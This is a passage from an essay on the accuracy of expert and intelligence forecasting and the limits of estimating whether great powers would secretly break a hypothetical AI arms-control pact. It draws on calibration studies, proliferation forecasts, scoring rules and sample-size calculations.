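*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found almost the reverse. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries attending staff colleges between 2015 and 2023. They gave 63,130 judgements on statements such as "NATO's members spend more money on defense than the rest of the world combined". Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

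The average official scored 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%, and 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.25. The officials did have some knowledge, since they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. But like Clara, they were too sure, and this outweighed the benefit of what they knew. Being less certain about everything would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

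They also tended to give too high a probability to whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked half of one group for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to 100% at most. Over 280 questions of this type, they added up to 110%. A minister who asks "Is China cheating?" may therefore get a higher estimate of cheating than one who asks "Is China complying?" and subtracts the answer from 100%.

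Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. Friedman presents this as good news, but officials who did the reading still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

### Why the Canadian analysts did so well

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) offers three explanations for the gap between the Canadian analysts and Tetlock's experts. The Canadian forecasts were short-term, with 59% covering less than six months and 96% less than a year, while many by Tetlock's experts covered five years or more. The Canadian analysts were also accountable to their superiors for what they wrote, whereas Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity. Finally, the Canadian questions may have been easier, since the analysts were almost perfectly right on over half of them. For forecasts over similar periods,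 the best teams in the Good Judgment Project had about the same Brier scores as the Canadians.

The third explanation, that the topics were easy, is contested. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate each question's difficulty and found good results on the harder ones too, but the experts rated them after the answers were known, when many surprises look obvious. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined a larger set of 3,622 Canadian forecasts, about 2,000 of which were clear enough to score. These were again accurate and underconfident, and the analysts did as well on their most authoritative judgements as on the rest, which counts against the third explanation.

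Another difference from the Canadians is that Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, on subjects many of them had never studied, and nobody reviewed their answers. Friedman says the surveys measure intuition. The two results are compatible if officials' first instincts are poor and a careful office corrects them. A defection estimate that a specialist team has debated for a month deserves more trust than one a general gives in a meeting.

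Short horizons and accountability are both hard to reproduce when forecasting compliance with a hypothetical AI pact. An analyst who says in 2027 that Russia has a 33% chance of breaking a ten-year pact may have retired before the outcome is known.

### The closest precedent

American intelligence forecasts of nuclear proliferation closely resemble estimates of defection. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored 199 of these judgements, made from 1957 to 1966, on whether other countries meant to acquire nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. Close to 80% were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over the period.

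| Judgement | Correct in 1957–58 | Correct in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country will seek nuclear weapons | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| The country will not | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |

In the 1950s, analysts wrongly expected several allies, including Canada, Japan and West Germany, to acquire nuclear weapons. When they treated an outcome as certain, it happened only 43% of the time. By the 1960s that figure was 94%. Miller credits the improvement to learning from the early mistakes. In an online appendix, Miller tests other explanations, such as new spy satellites and greater interest in proliferation under President Kennedy, and finds that they fit the timing or the pattern across countries badly.

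In the 1950s, analysts who saw that a country had reactors and engineers tended to infer that it wanted a bomb. An analyst estimating defection from an AI pact can easily make the same mistake, by learning that China could hide a million chips and inferring that it intends to. The people judging a new AI pact would also be more like the analysts of 1957 than those of 1966, because they would have no earlier mistakes to learn from.

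### AI systems as forecasters

Language models now forecast world events too. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test asks models and people the same questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in the models' training data. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best models were more accurate than the general public but less accurate than superforecasters. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In summer 2025 a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus tournament against hundreds of people.

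Models have become much more capable since then, so the gap may have closed. If so, they would be useful for questions like those in the Good Judgment Project. But this would be weak evidence that they can predict defection from a pact, because these tests also use questions that resolve within weeks or months. A model could estimate the risk of defection under fifty different sets of inspection terms in an afternoon, which no human panel could do. But if the model were wrong about the Chinese government's motives, all fifty estimates would contain the same error.

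### Too few treaties to learn from

If one analyst thinks states break 20% of great-power arms limits within ten years and another thinks they break 40%, they could test their estimates by counting breaches across a number of treaties. With too few treaties, the less accurate estimate could look better by chance.

Statisticians usually set two requirements. If the true rate is 20%, the test should wrongly reject it no more than 5% of the time (the significance level). If the true rate is 40%, the test should detect this at least 80% of the time (the power). The number of cases needed is then approximately

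*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 0.2)]² ≈ 36.

The square roots measure how much chance affects a single case at each rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. On average, 36 treaties would produce about 7 breaches if the first rate is right and about 14 if the second is. Detecting a smaller difference between the rates would require many more cases.

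| Rates to tell apart | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 36 |
| 10% and 20% | 86 |
| 20% and 30% | 137 |
| 5% and 10% | 185 |

The six nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow would be enough to reject a breach rate of 20% only if at least four had been breached. If the true rate were 40%, four or more breaches would occur only 18% of the time. Adding the eight states that declared chemical weapons brings the total to 14 cases, still far short of the 36 needed, and the cases aren't independent because Moscow appears in both sets. If the great powers signed one new AI pact every year, starting now, the 36th ten-year forecast would come due in 45 years.

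Much of the disagreement about defection is over differences such as 20% versus 40%. Two analysts who give those estimates may not learn in their lifetimes which of them is right, and neither can claim that the historical record refutes the other.

### When the answer stays hidden

Secret cheating can give the less accurate forecaster the better score. In the earlier example, a state has a 30% chance of cheating but only a 12% chance of cheating and getting caught. One forecaster puts the chance of cheating at 30% and another puts it at 12%. If the scorer could see all cheating, the first would have the better expected Brier score, 0.210 against 0.242 (lower is better). But a scorer who sees only detected cheating counts the rest as compliance, which gives the first 0.138 and the second 0.106. An agency that promoted forecasters on these scores would choose the less accurate one.

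Later evidence corrects some of these mistakes. An analyst who said in 1975 that Moscow would secretly break the biological weapons ban would have looked wrong for more than a decade. Miller could score judgements from the 1950s because historians have since established which governments were pursuing a bomb. The answers still vary slightly, and using another scholar's list of nuclear programmes lowers the share of correct judgements from 78% to 75%.

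### Forecasts about a pact nobody has signed

Analysts can score a forecast of what China would do under a pact only if the pact comes into being. If Metaculus' 9% probability of a US-China agreement before 2029 were typical of unsigned agreements, analysts who made one such forecast about each of 400 separate agreements could expect to score about 36 of them.

This also weakens forecasters' incentive to research a question. A forecaster with a 91% chance of never being scored on her answer has less reason to spend another day reading about chip inspections, and may give the first number that sounds sensible.

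### Ten years is a long time

Tetlock and colleagues found that errors grew with the length of the forecast. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the Brier score for proliferation and 0.005 for borders, or 0.04 and 0.10 over twenty years. We can only guess whether an AI pact is more like proliferation or borders. The number of countries able to build a bomb changes slowly, but the number of operations needed to train a given model may be falling by a factor of three each year.

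People also underestimate how much risk accumulates over time. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Tetlock's forecasters mostly raised their estimates by less than this calculation requires, as if they were anchored to their first number. An official who starts by estimating the chance of a breach before the next election could easily make the same mistake about a pact meant to last a generation.

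Surprises do the most harm to confident forecasters. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says that analysts do well when they project the present forward in a straight line, and worst when they try to predict a break with the norm or a wholly new development. The first secret attempt to build superintelligence would be both a break with the norm and a wholly new development.

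The Brier score gives forecasters little credit for taking the danger of such an attempt more seriously. If the attempt happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, where lower is better. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the same two forecasters would score 4.6 and 2.3. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score where missing a catastrophe is the mistake to avoid.

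### Experts who want something

Nearly everyone who has published a view on defection also advocates a policy. Dodge and Hochberg expect autocracies to cheat and oppose AI arms control, while Plan A predicts that a secret project would fail and recommends a deal. Advocating a policy doesn't make either view wrong, but a reader can't tell how much of each comes from evidence.

Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists in proliferation to exaggerate its danger, because alarm makes their field look important. The specialists did overestimate the danger, but by less than non-specialists did. A professional stake therefore doesn't always make a forecast unreliable, at least when the forecaster is anonymous and gains nothing from the answer.

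Inside government, analysts are under pressure to avoid blame. Tetlock and Mellers observe that the Brier score penalises missed events and false alarms equally, but an analyst who fails to predict a world war should not expect praise for being right about everything else. After a scandal over a missed warning, agencies tend to warn more often without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. An agency that had missed one hidden data centre might later report several that do not exist.

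Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps agree in advance on questions whose answers would count against one of them, and say how far each result would change their minds. A sceptic of arms control and a supporter might both forecast whether China would admit foreign inspectors to a chip factory within two years. If the sceptic says 2% and the supporter says 40%, the outcome will favour one forecast over the other. It would be weaker evidence about whether China would cheat afterwards.

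### Forecasts that make themselves true

An estimate of defection may influence the governments it describes. Suppose the United States and China are in a stag hunt, and each will keep a pact only while it thinks the other's chance of defecting is below 25%. The real chance is 20% for both. An American agency then leaks an estimate of 30%, and the United States quietly prepares to restart its own programme. China notices, raises its own estimate above 25% and prepares too. The pact collapses, which makes the agency's estimate seem more accurate than the correct estimate of 20% would have.

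A warning can also prevent the cheating it predicts. An estimate of 30% might persuade both governments to pay for better inspections, after which nobody cheats and the estimate seems too high. In either case, we can't tell from the outcome whether the estimate was right when the agency made it.

Keeping the estimate secret would reduce the first danger but also the useful second effect. Publishing the estimate together with what would lower it seems a better compromise. If the published estimate were "30%, or 15% if inspectors can enter chip factories", Beijing would know how to reduce American distrust, though it may also learn which inspections to resist.

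### Should analysts state a number at all?

In 1961 American military planners privately gave an invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30% chance of success, but in their written report to President Kennedy they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed.

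Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and others (2018) tested whether numerical probabilities carry more information than phrases such as "likely". They rounded each of 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the nearest of the broad categories that intelligence agencies use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had carried information.

The loss of accuracy on any one forecast is small. Suppose the right probability is 22% and the analyst writes "unlikely", which covers 20–45% under the American directive. A reader who assumes the middle of that range will read it as 32.5%, which adds only 0.011 to the expected Brier score. But the error may still change the decision. A government whose threshold for signing is a 25% chance of defection, as in the earlier example, should sign at 22% and refuse at 32.5%.

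Giving probabilities in words instead of numbers doesn't make people more modest either. Some of Friedman's NATO officials answered in words, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Vague words also prevent people from learning how accurate their judgements were. Miller had to leave out about a fifth of the American nuclear judgements because they were only claims that something "could" or "might" happen, which no event can prove wrong.

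Critics reply that giving a number implies knowledge that nobody has. They distinguish ordinary risk, where the possible outcomes and their frequencies are known, from deep uncertainty, where experts disagree about which outcomes are possible and what causes them. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, advisers' estimates of the probability that he was in the compound reportedly ranged from 35% to 95%. President Obama later wondered whether such figures "disguised uncertainty" instead of informing him. A figure such as 33% for an AI pact looks like a measurement, and people who quote it will leave out the assumptions behind it.

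Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts of advanced AI to organise scenarios, not as exact figures to base a plan on. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would be terrible. A government could prepare for defection in the same way.

The evidence for using numerical probabilities comes from questions with many precedents and quick answers, so it doesn't show that experts can distinguish 30% from 35% for a ten-year pact, and they very probably can't. But the critics' argument also applies to words. "Unlikely" is a vague claim about frequency, and a government that signs or refuses has in effect decided that the risk is below or above some level. Scenario planning avoids this judgment for precautions whose downsides are small enough that they are worth taking anyway. It can't do so when preparing for one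 danger means accepting more of another, as with a pact that would reduce the risk of a race but might leave its honest members behind. In such cases, a rough number with its assumptions stated seems better than a word.

### Practices that suit both sides

The simplest way to concede the critics' point is to give a range. An analyst might put the chance that Washington or Beijing breaks a hypothetical pact within ten years at 15–35%. If signing is worthwhile only when that chance is below 25%, the estimate can't settle whether to sign. But if better preparation for a betrayal raised the threshold to 50%, signing would be right anywhere in the range. The government would do better to spend its money on that preparation than on narrowing the estimate.

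Wide ranges can become an excuse, since 5–95% is never wrong. Analysts should also widen them in the right direction. Friedman advises officials to treat their 90% estimates as closer to 60%, and their 10% estimates as closer to 40%. That works for survey questions but would be terrible advice for rare events. Only 12% of the events in Tetlock's 25-year proliferation questions happened. A forecaster who said 40% every time would have scored 0.18, while one who said 12% would have scored 0.11 (lower is better). An overconfident analyst of defection should therefore move her estimate towards the base rate, or the range of base rates if she can't choose one, rather than towards 50%.

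Forecasters should state the pact's terms with each range, and two ranges for different terms are often more useful than one. A negotiator who reads "10–20% with inspectors in chip factories, 30–50% without" can estimate how much inspectors would reduce the risk of defection, even if both ranges are somewhat off.

Early indicators are events that an analyst can observe long before a pact fails. A party might turn away inspectors, file its chip records late, or draw more electricity than its declared data centres need. The analyst should decide beforehand how much each event would change her estimate. If a state that plans to cheat is twice as likely to refuse a visit as an honest one, a refusal raises a 20% estimate to 33%. Writing down that ratio in advance makes it harder to treat the same refusal as damning from Beijing and understandable from an ally. Sarma and colleagues similarly want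 governments to name the observations that would trigger a review of their AI plans.

When the estimate changes, the analyst should keep the old figure, with the date and the reason for the change, because people tend to remember their past estimates as more accurate than they were. Keeping records also partly makes up for having few treaties to learn from. An agency that made 18 forecasts a year about indicators, such as whether a party would file its next chip declaration on time, would have 36 scored forecasts within two years. These would show whether its analysts were as overconfident as Friedman's officials or as cautious as the Canadians, although skill at predicting late declarations may not carry over to predicting secret projects.
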